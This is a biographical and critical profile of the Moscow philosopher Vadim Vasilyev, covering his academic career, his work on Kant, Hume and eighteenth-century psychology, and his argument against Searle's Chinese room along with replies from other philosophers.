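# Vadim Vasilyev: A Professional Biography of the Moscow Philosopher

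## Who is Vadim Vasilyev, and what posts has he held?

Vadim Valeryevich Vasilyev (Вадим Валерьевич Васильев, also spelled "Vasiliev" in English) is a Russian philosopher and historian of philosophy at Lomonosov Moscow State University, where he heads the Department of the History of Foreign Philosophy. He was born in Barnaul, Siberia, in 1969. He established his reputation with studies of Immanuel Kant, David Hume and eighteenth-century psychology, and became one of Russia's best-known theorists of consciousness.

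Readers outside Russia may not have come across Vasilyev, mostly because of the language barrier. *Vasiliev's 'Consciousness and Things'* (Beavitt, 2023) presents his 2014 book to people who do not read Russian. Thomas Beavitt had to translate the book first because nobody had published an English version. He lists seven monographs and more than 80 articles by Vasilyev. Some of the theoretical papers exist in English, but most of the long books, which develop the arguments more fully, do not. Beavitt, a sympathetic reviewer, credits the 2014 book with an "almost classic status" in Russian philosophy.

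Vasilyev considers himself an analytic philosopher, working in the tradition of explicit argument and conceptual analysis that dominates English-speaking universities. Much of his theoretical work concerns the hard problem of consciousness, the question of why subjective experience accompanies brain activity. A physiologist might trace every signal that a burn sends to the brain and still be unable to explain why it hurts. In *Кантоведческие исследования на кафедре ИЗФ* ("Kant Studies at the Department"), Vasilyev and Evgeny Loginov (2024) mention the related questions of whether experience is physical, whether the brain produces it, and whether it affects the brain in turn.

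### Education and career

Vasilyev described his training to Irina Shchedrina, an editor at the journal *Voprosy Filosofii*, in *С философией точно ничего не случится* (2020) ("Nothing Will Happen to Philosophy"). He decided on philosophy after reading a book on it in the tenth form. Moscow was his first choice and the Siberian city of Tomsk his fallback. Because he had won a gold medal for his school results, he needed to pass only one examination, and he entered the Faculty of Philosophy in 1986, as perestroika, Mikhail Gorbachev's reform programme, was getting under way. He remembers a very mixed student body that included unofficial artists, Marxists, existentialists, people bent on politics, and secret preachers who passed round uncensored literature. The teachers who impressed him most were Gennady Mayorov, who lectured on ancient philosophy, and Alexander Dobrokhotov, who ran the seminars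 in the history of philosophy. He points out that both were historians of philosophy, so his choice of specialism was more or less made. The army drafted students at the time, and after his military service he went to the Department of the History of Foreign Philosophy, where he has stayed ever since.

He graduated in 1993, and the department immediately hired him as a junior research fellow. He credits Anatoly Zotov, then head of the department, and Vasily Sokolov, its patriarch, for the job in his 2021 tribute *К юбилею профессора А.Ф. Зотова* ("For Professor A. F. Zotov's Anniversary").

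Vasilyev then earned two research degrees. In 1995 he became a Candidate of Sciences, a Russian degree roughly equivalent to a PhD, with a thesis on Kant's deduction of the categories, the argument that certain basic concepts, such as causality, must apply to everything we can experience. In 2002 he became a Doctor of Sciences, a higher degree that requires a further dissertation, with a thesis on the doctrine of the soul in eighteenth-century Western Europe. Beavitt translates this second degree as "Doctor of Philosophy", which an English reader could easily mistake for an ordinary PhD.

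By 2003 Vasilyev was a professor. In 2004, on the initiative of the dean, Vladimir Mironov, he succeeded Zotov as head of the department. Vasilyev gave that year both to Shchedrina and in the tribute to Zotov, but *Анатолию Федоровичу Зотову* (2011) ("To Anatoly Fyodorovich Zotov"), a birthday notice in the journal *Filosofskie nauki*, gives Zotov's term as 1987 to 2005. Vasilyev is probably the more reliable source on when he took over. In either year he was in his mid-thirties and barely a decade out of his student years.

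Vasilyev is a corresponding member of the Russian Academy of Sciences, the lower of its two ranks of elected member, below academician. The year of his election is easy to get wrong, because the notice on the website of the Moscow Center for Consciousness Studies, which he co-directs, is dated 9 January 2022 (hardproblem.ru's *Professor Vadim Vasilyev has been elected a corresponding member*, 2022). The site dates hardproblem.ru's *Professor Vasilyev is 50!* (2022) one day later, but he was born in 1969 and turned 50 in 2019. These must be the dates on which someone uploaded old notices.

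The Russian Academy of Sciences elected Vasilyev a corresponding member in November 2019. Its list of approved candidates includes him under philosophy (Russian Academy of Sciences, 2019), and the general assembly of 14–15 November elected every candidate that the divisions had approved (Presidium of the Russian Academy of Sciences, 2019). There were 1,502 candidates for 171 seats at this rank, nearly nine for each. The Academy filled 26 seats reserved for candidates under 56, and Vasilyev almost certainly took one of them, since his is one of exactly 26 names marked with an asterisk on the list. After the election, the Academy had 1,144 corresponding members and 898 academicians.

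Moscow State University still listed Vasilyev as head of department and corresponding member in a draft order on its postgraduate admissions boards, *Об утверждении комиссий* (2025) ("On the Approval of Boards"). He was to chair one of the two boards in the history of philosophy. He founded the consciousness centre with Dmitry Volkov in 2009, and its undated staff page, hardproblem.ru's *People*, lists him as co-director alongside Robert Howell, a professor at the State University of New York. According to the centre's notice, when he was elected to the Academy he also chaired the expert council on philosophy of the Higher Attestation Commission, the state body that oversees the award of research degrees.

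### The department he inherited

The department has specialists in Eastern, ancient, medieval and modern philosophy, and its courses cover philosophy up to the present century. Kant has had a special place there from early on. Vasilyev and Loginov trace this to Teodor Oizerman, who headed the department in the 1950s and 1960s and gave it its present form. Oizerman knew Kant's work well, and he persuaded Valentin Asmus to join as a professor. Asmus published a general study of Kant's philosophy for the 250th anniversary of Kant's birth, which Vasilyev and Loginov still think worth reading. Their pupils continued this interest in Kant. V. N. Kuznetsov devoted much of a textbook on classical German philosophy to him, and Dobrokhotov, the teacher Vasilyev had admired in his student days, wrote a monograph on the category of being that showed how much Kant owed to his predecessors. Yuri Melvil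 headed the department before Zotov.

In the mid-2000s, at about the time Vasilyev took over, the department ran the International Kant Interview. It asked more than a hundred people in thirteen countries what Kant's most important achievements and main mistakes were, and what progress scholars had made in understanding him. Those who replied included Peter Strawson, Richard Rorty and Peter Singer, together with leading Kant scholars from Germany, the United States and Russia. The answers became a book, *100 Etudes on Kant*. Many of the Russian participants avoided the question about Kant's mistakes, while the English-speaking ones answered it readily.

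For Kant's 300th anniversary in 2024, the dean, Alexei Kozyrev, and Roman Svetlov of the Immanuel Kant Baltic Federal University proposed that the department produce a collective volume on Kant and the philosophy of mind. Members of the department, including Vasilyev, wrote or co-wrote eight of its chapters. The choice of subject partly reflected Vasilyev's tenure, since the department was by then known for research on consciousness as well as on Kant. Some of the department's younger members also run a philosophical journal, *Finikovyi kompot* ("Date Palm Compote"), under Loginov, a former student of Vasilyev's. The consciousness centre helps fund the journal, and Vasilyev told Shchedrina that he and his colleagues try not to interfere in its editorial policy. He ranked it among perhaps the ten leading philosophical journals in Russia, but admitted that it came out more like a yearbook.

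Vasilyev models his leadership on Zotov's. In the tribute he recalls a group of equals, without regimentation or fear, who competed at holiday parties in learning and good-natured mockery while the junior staff watched as if at the theatre. Zotov did not care much for routine administration, but he liked to open meetings with long speeches that started with an item of business and wandered into cultural history. Vasilyev once skipped a lecture by the American philosopher Thomas Nagel to hear one of these speeches, though he adds that he had already been to another of Nagel's lectures.

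Vasilyev did not adopt Zotov's conception of philosophy. Zotov was well trained in physics and had attended Lev Landau's famous theoretical seminars, yet in his main historical book he sharply separated philosophy from science and placed it nearer to literature, painting and religion. His sympathies were with continental philosophy, and in the late 1990s his favourite was the French philosopher Gilles Deleuze, whose importance he debated heatedly with Kuznetsov. Vasilyev holds nearly the opposite view, and it determines what he thinks a professional philosopher is.

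### How he sees the profession

He explained that view at length in *О персональной философии* ("On Personal Philosophy"; Vasilyev and Reznik, 2021), a published dialogue with Yuri Reznik, a social philosopher at the Academy's Institute of Philosophy. Vasilyev sees philosophy as above all a theoretical attempt to make progress on the great metaphysical problems. He distinguishes it from wisdom, which he describes as concentrated experience combined with trained judgement. People who are not philosophers, in his view, may well have wisdom. He advises young philosophers to judge themselves by whether they have contributed anything at all to solving one of the great problems.

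Administration gets in the way of this. He says he sought none of his posts, but other people asked him each time and he felt awkward refusing, though he still refused a good deal. He takes comfort in knowing that even scholars as absent-minded as Sergei Averintsev and Mikhail Gasparov had been in charge of things.

Reznik raised the subject of political independence by citing Nikolai Berdyaev, the Russian religious philosopher, who held that a philosopher may serve neither the state nor a party, nor even an academy. Vasilyev thinks a philosopher employed by a university can still be free, because he distinguishes working inside an institution from serving somebody's interest in power, which Berdyaev did not. In his view, a person who serves such an interest is a propagandist or an ideologist and has stopped being a philosopher. He had noticed more and more talk in Russia that philosophers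 ought to become ideologists, and he opposed the idea, though he accepted that philosophers may have political preferences like anyone else. He said that he had never served anyone's power and did not intend to, and that he had so far found no conflict between a university post and freedom to think, at least at Moscow State University. He was speaking in 2021 as a head of department there, and this is only his own account of his workplace.

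He was harder on those who work outside institutions. He argued that there can be free artists but hardly free scientists, because people who call themselves that tend to be dilettantes. In his view philosophy is much closer to science than to art, so "free philosophers" are untrained fantasists and can be of no use. Yet a moment earlier, when asked whether any outsider besides Spinoza had achieved important results, he had named Hume and Arthur Schopenhauer and rated their results above Spinoza's. A remark from earlier in the conversation partly resolves the conflict. He said he distrusts non-professional philosophers because anyone who acquires a profession has to go through an apprenticeship. On that reading, philosophers need to have learned from other philosophers, as Hume and Schopenhauer plainly had, but they don't need a salaried post, so "no use" is too strong a verdict on those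 who work outside institutions.

Reznik did not accept it either. His work for the Russian Philosophical Society brings him together with dilettantes and fantasists, and he saw no reason to push them away, because philosophy has room for amateurs and the merely curious, and people can be useful in different ways. He also complained that reporting targets, grants and official standards severely constrain professionals. He felt that he had suppressed his own "philosopher by vocation", who now appears only occasionally, in the dialogues he writes with an imaginary cat called Kuzya. Vasilyev replied that he rather envied him the cat. He has no popular philosophy of his own, and once began a popular book on free will but soon dropped it. He grants that popularising has cultural value, but he is more drawn to training professionals. He had never had to suppress a vocation, since he had always worked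 on what interested him, and he put this down to luck. His reply is candid, but it does not answer Reznik's complaint for philosophers who have been less lucky.

The two men hold similar views on the official standards, at least. Vasilyev had told Shchedrina a year earlier that he sided with the scholars protesting against the education ministry's plans to rate the humanities by counting publications. He said the ministry's officials must be made to take scholars' opinions into account. He wanted articles in the leading Russian journals to get the highest scores, those in leading international journals to get high scores, and those in second-rate journals to get none. Independent commissions of the Academy would draw up the lists of journals and judge the books. The only benefit he saw in such counting was that it might push people to publish in good journals. He was still cheerful about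 philosophy's prospects, and cited a comparison of American students in which philosophers did best across a range of tests. He thought their education explained this at least in part, though clever students may also be more likely to choose philosophy.

Reznik's last political question was whether anyone could be a liberal philosopher in a society where, he said, philosophy had always served some official set of values. Vasilyev answered that culture does in a sense give philosophers their values, but that they can still examine where those values come from. His work on free will had persuaded him that the concepts of freedom and happiness are closely linked, so he found liberal attitudes congenial, provided people understood them properly. He takes them to mean respect for people and for their right to do what they want, so far as this is compatible with the same right in others and with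 the survival of society and the human race. He does not equate them with anarchy or permissiveness. He conceded that such ideas might not fit some Russian realities very well, but said this did not much trouble him. He was not calling on anyone to pursue grand political change. He tried to behave as a decent citizen of a prosperous country would, and would be glad if others found his example useful.

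## What did he contribute to the history of philosophy?

Vasilyev's main subjects as a historian are Kant, Hume and the eighteenth-century philosophy of the soul. His article *Hume: Between Leibniz and Kant* appeared abroad in April 1993, the year he graduated, in *Hume Studies*, the journal of the Hume Society.

### Hume between Leibniz and Kant

Kant wrote that Hume woke him from his "dogmatic slumber", and the dogma was largely the metaphysics of Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz. Vasilyev wanted to show that Hume's own ideas also link Leibniz to Kant, because Hume took a good deal from Leibniz. Hume never quoted Leibniz's works directly, openly criticised his views or said he had read him, so Vasilyev drew his evidence from the *Abstract*, Hume's own summary of his *Treatise of Human Nature*. There Hume reports Leibniz's complaint that logicians explain strict proof at length but neglect probability,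 and he names three books with this fault. Leibniz makes the same complaint about the same three books in his *Theodicy*. Vasilyev concludes that Hume very probably knew the *Theodicy*. Hume certainly knew the passage, though he could have read it in somebody else's account of the book.

One idea Vasilyev finds in both Leibniz and Hume is a distinction between two kinds of truth. Anyone who denies a truth of mathematics contradicts themselves. But to suppose, in Leibniz's example, that Spinoza died in Leiden and not in The Hague is false without being contradictory. Hume made nearly the same distinction, and like Leibniz he treated whatever we can distinctly conceive as possible.

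Another is pre-established harmony, which Vasilyev put in his subtitle. Leibniz held that mind and body never act on each other. God made each run through its own states so that the two always agree, like two unconnected clocks that keep the same time. In *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), Hume instead wrote of a kind of pre-established harmony between the course of nature and the succession of our ideas. We have seen fire burn, so we expect the next fire to burn, and it does. Reason cannot prove that nature will carry on as before, so Hume attributed the agreement to custom, an instinct that nature has given us.

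Kant faced the same question of why our ways of thinking fit the world. He rejected the answer that a creator had matched our minds to nature in advance. If that were so, he argued, we would have to think of events as having causes without knowing that they really had them.

### The cellars of Kant's metaphysics

Kant's own answer was the transcendental deduction of the categories, the subject of Vasilyev's first dissertation and first monograph. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Transcendental Arguments* explains that the word "deduction" comes from German law, where it meant an argument that justified a claim to property by its history. The categories are concepts, such as unity, reality and cause, that come from the understanding rather than the senses. Kant wanted to show what right we have to apply them to things.

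Cause is the clearest example of why the categories need justifying. We see one ball strike another and the second ball move, but we never see that it had to move. Kant accepted Hume's point that observation cannot supply this necessity. But if our own minds supply it, Kant has to explain why events should conform to it. He raised the general problem in a letter to Marcus Herz in 1772, nine years before he published the *Critique of Pure Reason*.

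His solution, roughly, starts from the point that experience is more than a stream of sensations. To experience a ship moving downstream, I must hold its successive positions together in a single consciousness. I must also distinguish the order of events from the order in which I notice them. I can do this only by combining my sensations according to rules, and the categories are the most general of these rules. Anything that did not fit them could never become an object of my experience. The categories therefore apply to everything we can experience, but we have no right to use them to claim knowledge of anything beyond that.

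Much of this is obscure. Even if I must combine my sensations somehow, it does not obviously follow that every event must have a cause. Huaping Lu-Adler points out in *The Subjective Deduction and Kant's Methodological Skepticism* that Kant also did not explain why the mind should produce these particular categories. Kant was dissatisfied enough to rewrite the argument for the second edition. Nathan Bauer, in *The Shortest Way*, finds the same two parts in both versions. Kant first argues that we need the categories to unify what the senses give us, then tries to explain how two different faculties can be connected in this way. Bauer reads the new version as a response to an early reviewer, Johann Schultz, who had found the second part unsatisfactory.

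Vasilyev's *The Cellars of Kantian Metaphysics* (1998) is a 160-page book on the origins, structure and importance of Kant's deduction. Vasilyev and Loginov call the deduction the "dark core" of Kant's philosophy, which explains the book's title. Beavitt translates the title as *Foundations of Kantian Metaphysics*. The book's account of the deduction's origins includes some twenty pages on Hume's part in waking Kant, the other half of the 1993 article's subject. Vasilyev does not seem to think that Kant's proof succeeds. Beavitt, summarising the 2014 book, writes of the deduction's "apparent failure" to show that the objects of experience must correspond to our basic concepts.

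Two years after *The Cellars*, Vasilyev and S. A. Chernov published a 752-page Russian translation of Kant's manuscripts. It contains preparatory material for the *Critique of Pure Reason* and the *Opus postumum*, which Kant left unfinished at his death. Kant published very little in the decade before the *Critique*, so his private notes are among the best evidence of how he arrived at the deduction. Russian readers can use the translation to check accounts of the deduction's origins, including Vasilyev's.

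### Eighteenth-century psychology

Vasilyev wrote his second dissertation on the theories of the soul that philosophers held long before psychology became a laboratory science. These philosophers argued over whether the soul was a simple substance, how it was related to the body, and how sensation, thought and will fitted together. He then wrote two books on these theories, *History of Philosophical Psychology in 18th-Century Western Europe* (2003) and *Philosophical Psychology in the Age of Enlightenment* (2010). The first has 559 pages and came out the year after he defended the dissertation. Evgeniy Blinov (2020), in *Deciphering Hume*, calls it a benchmark study.

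The second book covers much the same ground and gives more than ninety pages to Hume's philosophy of mind, which Vasilyev sets among the psychological theories of the time. Hume held in the *Treatise* that the self is only a bundle of perceptions, but soon afterwards he admitted that he could not say what ties the bundle together. He had earlier been willing to explain mental processes by "animal spirits", a fine fluid then thought to run through the nerves. The book left Vasilyev wondering why Hume had "forgotten" that physiology might help, a question he raised in 2010 and answered ten years later in a book on Hume.

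### Was Hume a sceptic?

Vasilyev argued in *Was Hume a Skeptic?* (2014), and again in *David Hume: Classical and Modern Interpretations* (2021), against the familiar story that Hume took British empiricism, the view that all knowledge comes from experience, to its logical end and found that it left us knowing almost nothing. That story goes back to Kant and to Thomas Reid, who founded the Scottish philosophy of common sense.

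Vasilyev starts from the ancient meaning of "sceptic". A true sceptic looks for contradictions in the traditional questions of philosophy, suspends judgement on them, and finds this pleasant. Hume found contradictions, but they made him melancholy, and he kept trying to remove them, sometimes for years. He never succeeded with the bundle theory of the self, and his solution to the conflict between our belief in external bodies and the arguments against it was sketchy. But he worked out detailed answers to the paradoxes of infinite divisibility and to the question of how people with the same human nature can disagree so much about right and wrong. Hume told his friend Gilbert Elliot that he was pleased with the second answer. He also said that such solutions may not always come easily, because the problems are hard or because one is unlucky, but that one should keep looking.

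Vasilyev also criticizes the main rival interpretation. Norman Kemp Smith, a Scottish historian of philosophy, proposed in 1905 that Hume was chiefly a naturalist who studied human instincts by observation and experiment. Vasilyev objects that this neglects the end of the first book of the *Treatise*, which he calls a sceptical manifesto. Kemp Smith also saw Hume's ethics as a continuation of Francis Hutcheson's, but Hutcheson believed in a special moral sense, whereas Hume traced morality to sympathy, which we would now call empathy. Vasilyev's work on the Scottish Enlightenment consists mostly of comparisons like this one, centred on Hume.

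His most original objection concerns method. In *Hume's Methodology and the Science of Human Nature*, a paper in English, he compares the words Hume uses in the *Treatise* and the *Enquiry*. In the introduction to the *Treatise*, Hume uses "experience" four times and, when discussing his method, "experiments" five times and "observation" three times. In the corresponding section of the *Enquiry*, he never uses "experience" or "experiments", and "observation" no longer refers to his method. Later in the *Enquiry*, Hume praises Descartes' procedure of starting from self-evident principles and advancing by sure steps.

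Vasilyev then points out that Hume's best-known argument is itself a deduction. Hume asks why we expect the future to resemble the past. We cannot demonstrate that it will, because we can conceive of nature changing, and nobody can demonstrate a thing if its opposite is conceivable. Nor can we infer it from past experience, because every such inference already assumes it. So the expectation must come from custom. Hume reaches this conclusion by defining two kinds of reasoning and working out what follows, not by experiment.

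An obvious objection is that Hume says in the same *Enquiry* that demonstration belongs only to mathematics. Vasilyev replies that Hume recognised a more modest kind of deduction, the syllogism, which clarifies ideas by defining them. Hume's example is that where there is no property there can be no injustice, which follows at once if injustice means a violation of property. The reply is ingenious, but Vasilyev admits that Hume had no explicit theory of such syllogisms and that he himself has had to reconstruct one. He also accepts that Hume's later works on morals and the passions openly endorse experiment, so the evidence for a rationalist Hume comes mainly from one book.

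Whether Hume was a sceptic depends largely on the definition. He sometimes called himself one. Helen Beebee (2014), in *Hume on inductive scepticism*, describes a reading on which the label clearly fits, because Hume, unlike Descartes, finds no solid foundation for our beliefs about the external world. A sceptic of this kind need not enjoy the situation or give up inquiry. Vasilyev allows that Hume was a sceptic in a weak sense, as someone who doubts, investigates and accepts that we cannot give rational grounds for everything. That concedes a lot, since many readers mean little more than this when they call Hume a sceptic. Vasilyev is more convincing about Hume's intentions, because someone who spends years trying to remove contradictions does not want to be left with them.

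### The riddles of Hume

*David Hume and the Riddles of His Philosophy* (2020) brings this work together in 704 pages. It begins with a survey of Hume's main ideas, continues with an intellectual biography of about 500 pages, and ends with a short part on interpretation.

Vasilyev thinks that a manuscript book Hume burned was a treatise on natural religion from 1729–31 and an early version of the *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion*, which came out after Hume's death. Hume wrote in 1751 that he had recently burned the old book, which he had written before he was twenty. The historian M. A. Stewart took it to be Hume's reading notes. *Positive Philosopher with Restless Imagination* (Loginov 2020) reports Vasilyev's reply that Hume calls it a book he wrote, and that nobody needs to burn reading notes. In *Hume Unknown* (2014), Vasilyev had already identified a surviving fragment on evil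 as a copy of one of the book's sections.

He uses this lost book against Paul Russell, who reads the sceptical arguments of the *Treatise* as an attack on religion. Vasilyev says that Hume had already dealt with religion by then and so must have had other aims. This does not follow, because a young man who had just written a book against the proofs of God's existence might well have continued attacking religion in his next one.

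Vasilyev infers the order in which Hume wrote the *Treatise* by comparing how often Hume uses "mind" and "soul". "Soul" suggests a substance, so Hume should have used it less as he came to think of the mind as a collection of perceptions. The texts that are certainly early do contain it more often. On this basis Vasilyev puts the introduction and the first part of Book 1 first, then Book 2 on the passions and a first draft of Book 3 on morals, and finally the rest of Book 1. He does not try to order the chapters of Book 3 because Hume revised them so heavily. Revision could have changed the word counts elsewhere too, so the proposed order is only a reasonable hypothesis.

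Vasilyev's interpretation gives him a solution to the puzzle about the self in Hume. On this reading, Hume at first relied on animal spirits to explain why one idea calls up another. Then, partly under George Berkeley's influence, he came to think that we have no grounds for believing in physical things outside our perceptions. Animal spirits are physical, so he could no longer appeal to them. He had already argued against a soul that holds our perceptions together, so he could no longer explain what held them together.

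Other riddles are conceptual. Hume defines a cause as something that the effect always follows, and also as something without which the effect would not have occurred. The first definition makes a cause sufficient for its effect and the second makes it necessary, yet Hume treats them as equivalent. Vasilyev says they are equivalent only if events of one type always have causes of one type. Even then, a cause may not be sufficient, because a moving ball will not move another ball that is glued to the table. Vasilyev proposes counting all the relevant conditions as part of the cause.

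He also rejects the usual reading of Hume's remark about "is" and "ought", which philosophers quote as proof that no moral conclusion follows from facts. He thinks Hume meant only that an explanation of morality must include facts about our feelings as well as external facts. Loginov finds this persuasive as history, but adds that the principle people wrongly attribute to Hume may still be true.

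Loginov and Artem Besedin, who both reviewed *David Hume and the Riddles of His Philosophy*, are Vasilyev's colleagues. Both admire the book but have criticisms. In his youth Hume wrote of a "new scene of thought" that had opened to him, and Vasilyev suggests that this was simply philosophical argument. Besedin (2021) finds it odd that a boy already keen on philosophy would have needed a revelation to discover philosophical argument. He also would have liked the wider European background and a proper discussion of Hume's political philosophy in the opening survey.

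Blinov, who comes from outside the department, goes further. He ranks the book among the best Russian histories of philosophy of the past decade, but thinks Vasilyev makes Hume too tidy. Vasilyev prefers the polished *Enquiry* to the wilder *Treatise* and dismisses some of the hardest problems in the earlier book as ideas that Hume outgrew. Blinov asks why philosophers would still argue about personal identity if Hume's difficulty came only from mixing two outdated theories, and why anyone should go on reading Hume if all the riddles have answers. This is a fair objection to Vasilyev's treatment of the self, since a problem can still be real after an author drops it because it no longer suits his book.

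### The Kant Interview and later work

Vasilyev edited *100 Etudes on Kant* (2005), which came out of his department's International Kant Interview. Besides Russians, the respondents included the philosophers Onora O'Neill and Barry Stroud and the Kant specialists Dieter Henrich, Paul Guyer, Henry Allison and Allen Wood. Everyone answered the same questions, so readers can compare the replies directly. Vasilyev and Loginov note a strong interest in Kant's moral philosophy and his theory of freedom. Many of the Russians avoided the question about Kant's mistakes, but Vasilyev and Loginov do not explain why. The Russians may have felt more reverence for Kant, or they may have thought that a historian should explain a philosopher rather than judge him. The respondents were eminent people, not a random sample, so the contrast with the English-speaking replies is only suggestive.

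Vasilyev has also translated works by less famous authors. One is a 1790 treatise on the human spirit and its relation to the world, which bears the name A. Kolyvanov. He has translated Frederick Copleston's history of philosophy from Fichte to Nietzsche and Leslie Stevenson's *Ten Theories of Human Nature* from English. He has also reconstructed Ludwig Wittgenstein's 1935 visit to Moscow.

For the 300th anniversary of Kant's birth in 2024, Vasilyev published an annotated translation of about two thirds of C. C. E. Schmid's dictionary of Kant's terms. Schmid's was the first such dictionary, and Kant approved of Schmid's work. Vasilyev used the fourth edition of 1798, the fullest, and modernised the entries. He and Loginov still consider the dictionary one of the best of its kind, and few others exist in Russian. In April 2024 he also gave a plenary lecture at the Kant congress in Kaliningrad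 on the unsolved riddles of Kant's philosophy.

Vasilyev also wrote a chapter for the anniversary on Colin McGinn, a British philosopher who had taken part in the Kant Interview. McGinn believes that humans cannot solve the problem of how mind and body are related. His view resembles Kant's idea that human knowledge has limits, and he first presented it in Kantian terms. Vasilyev argues that McGinn reached his view independently and turned to Kant only afterwards for support. He adds that McGinn's claim is ambiguous, and that the supposedly unsolvable part of the problem is only a small part of it. He also doubts that Kant fits well into present-day debates about consciousness. Any full theory must now say whether two people could be physically identical yet differ mentally, and whether mental states affect behaviour. Vasilyev finds it hard to get a clear answer to either question from Kant's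 writings.

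## How did he come to work on consciousness?

Vasilyev came to the philosophy of mind gradually. In November 2006, four years after his dissertation on eighteenth-century theories of the soul, he took part in a Moscow conference on consciousness with a paper on whether a computer could understand anything. In 2009 he published his first book on consciousness and founded the Moscow Center for Consciousness Studies with Dmitry Volkov. He kept working on history as well, and his second book on Enlightenment psychology came out in 2010.

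In his dialogue with Reznik, Vasilyev gave no particular reason for the change, saying only that he switches from one metaphysical problem to another and tries to make some progress on each. But he also said that the classical philosophers tried to reason rigorously about a few fundamental questions, including how consciousness is related to the body, and that analytic philosophers continue this tradition today. If he is right, a historian of Hume and Kant who takes up consciousness is still working on much the same questions, but is now trying to answer them himself.

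Vasilyev does not consider himself a typical analytic philosopher. He told Reznik that the average one rejects the idea that the mind acts on the body and has little regard for armchair methods. He placed his own views near the edge of the movement and was glad of it, because he thought everything at the centre had ossified long ago.

### The Gryaznov conferences

The Faculty of Philosophy held the conference on 17–18 November 2006 in memory of Alexander Gryaznov, a Moscow specialist in analytic philosophy who had died in 2001. It had held a similar one in 2003. Vasilyev was one of three chief editors of the 480-page proceedings, *Philosophy of Mind: Classics and Modernity* (2007). One part covers the classical tradition, with papers on Daoism, the Stoics, Descartes, Spinoza, Locke and Kant. The other covers analytic philosophy and includes a paper by Volkov on the "strong version" of artificial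 intelligence. Vasilyev's paper is also in this part, although most readers would have known him as a Kant and Hume scholar.

A third Gryaznov conference followed on 6–7 November 2009. According to hardproblem.ru's *International Conference on Philosophy of Mind* (2018), the organisers wanted to relate the analytic debate both to its origins in classical philosophy and to experimental science.

### Coca-Cola and the Chinese room

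Vasilyev's 2006 paper, "Coca-Cola and the Secret of the Chinese Room", is about a thought experiment that the American philosopher John Searle published in 1980. Roger Schank and his colleagues had written programs that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, is served a badly burnt one and storms out without paying. Readers infer that he did not eat it, though this is never stated, and a computer with enough stored information about restaurants can give the same answer. Schank's group took this to mean that the computer understood the story.

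Searle imagined doing a computer's job by hand. He knows no Chinese, and he sits in a room with a stock of Chinese characters and a rulebook in English. People outside pass him questions in Chinese, and the rules tell him which characters to send back. His replies look like those of a Chinese speaker, but he understands neither the questions nor the replies. Searle argued that a computer does no more than he does, so it does not understand either. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* puts it, computers "merely use syntactic rules to manipulate symbol strings". He was arguing against strong artificial intelligence, the thesis that a suitably programmed machine really understands. He did not deny that a machine might imitate intelligent behaviour, which Vasilyev calls weak artificial intelligence.

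Vasilyev thinks the thought experiment, properly interpreted, proves the opposite of what Searle intended. Suppose that before it starts, Vasilyev goes into the room and leaves a can of Coca-Cola on the table. He then asks Searle, in Chinese, what is directly in front of him. The correct reply is "a can of Coca-Cola", but only an omniscient author could have known to include that answer in the rulebook. "What time is it?" raises the same problem. The answers to such questions depend on where and when somebody asks them, so no fixed set of rules for combining characters can supply them.

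The rules could instead require Searle to look at the table or a clock and choose a character according to what he sees. But as Sepetyi (2017) explains in *Can the Chinese Robot Think?*, he would then soon guess what the characters meant. If he has to write one character when it is raining and another when it is sunny, for example, he is starting to learn Chinese.

The remaining option is to put the room inside a robot with a camera and limbs. Searle had already considered this and thought it changed nothing, because the camera's signals would just be more meaningless symbols to him. Vasilyev replies that it changes the experiment completely, because the robot needs another program to connect Chinese characters with what its camera picks up. If Searle knew that program, he would learn which characters go with which things and begin to understand them. If he doesn't know it, he is running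 only part of the robot's program, and we can't conclude anything about the whole robot from his ignorance. We can then suppose that the robot understands the questions even though the man inside it does not.

So far this shows only that the robot might understand. Vasilyev goes further with an argument about "causal trajectories", which Smirnov (2012), in *Chinese Room, Chinese Robot and 'System Response'*, mentions but does not examine. Vasilyev concludes that if anyone can program intelligent behaviour, the system that runs the program must have conscious states, so nothing could perfectly imitate a mind without having one. He does not claim that anyone can write such a program. His conclusion also does not apply to a program that only combines written symbols, since he thinks such a program could not fully imitate a person.

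In his 2012 book on the American philosopher Daniel Dennett, which Smirnov quotes, Volkov called the attack with the can original but said that it broke the analogy between the room and a rational agent. The table is inside the room, so a question about it is like a question about the inside of your head. You cannot say how many neurons you have, or rule out by introspection that a can of cola sits between the halves of your brain, and nobody thinks you irrational for that. Volkov still liked Vasilyev's strategy and looked for a better question. He suggested that a rational agent should be able to tell ten minutes from ten days, and that no rulebook could contain the right answer in advance. Smirnov replies that the rules could make the man repeat some routine action, mark his book each time, and then estimate from the marks how much time had passed.

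Smirnov also argues that we should compare the room with a person who sits in the dark and communicates only by text. Such a person could reasonably answer that there is no clock and that they do not know the time. The disagreement is about what the room has to imitate. The room cannot match the answers of a Chinese speaker at the same table, who would see the can. It may well match those of a Chinese speaker at the other end of a text connection, which was all the original experiment required. Vasilyev prefers a more demanding "total Turing test", which covers perception and movement as well as language. His argument is strong if we accept that standard, but Searle's opponents had usually claimed understanding for machines that met a much lower one.

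Sepetyi, a philosopher at Zaporizhzhya State Medical University in Ukraine, argues against the next step, that Searle would learn Chinese if he knew the robot's whole program. A camera sends a computer only numbers. Searle might pass out a sheet with "235, 245, 655", get back "123, 545, 36789, 25", and look up what to do next. He could follow every rule without knowing whether the numbers came from a camera or a thermometer. This seems right, because the program connects characters with states of the computer's memory, not with cans or clocks. A clever person might guess what the numbers stood for, but that would take thought beyond following the rules.

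Sepetyi admits this does not show that the robot as a whole lacks understanding. To show that, he imagines two identical robots. One explores the world for a long time while the other stays switched off. A programmer then copies the explorer's memory into the unused robot and turns it on. Sepetyi thinks the copy understands nothing, since it has never dealt with the world and can answer its first questions just by manipulating symbols. He concludes that the explorer understands nothing either, because it contains the same information. The weak point is the claim about the copy, which Sepetyi bases on Searle's original argument. Anyone who already thinks a whole robot can understand will say that the copy understands from the moment it starts.

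Like Searle, Smirnov does not believe that a program gives symbols meaning by matching them with data from a camera, because meaning needs somebody to interpret it. But he agrees with Vasilyev that the man's ignorance does not settle whether the whole system understands. Smirnov's example is an astronaut on Mars whose brain stays on the ship and controls the body by radio. A man with a rulebook stands by to replace the brain, and for a while he produces exactly the same signals. He has no idea what they mean, while the astronaut understands what is happening. The man who follows the rules and the system he belongs to are therefore different subjects, and one may understand what the other does not.

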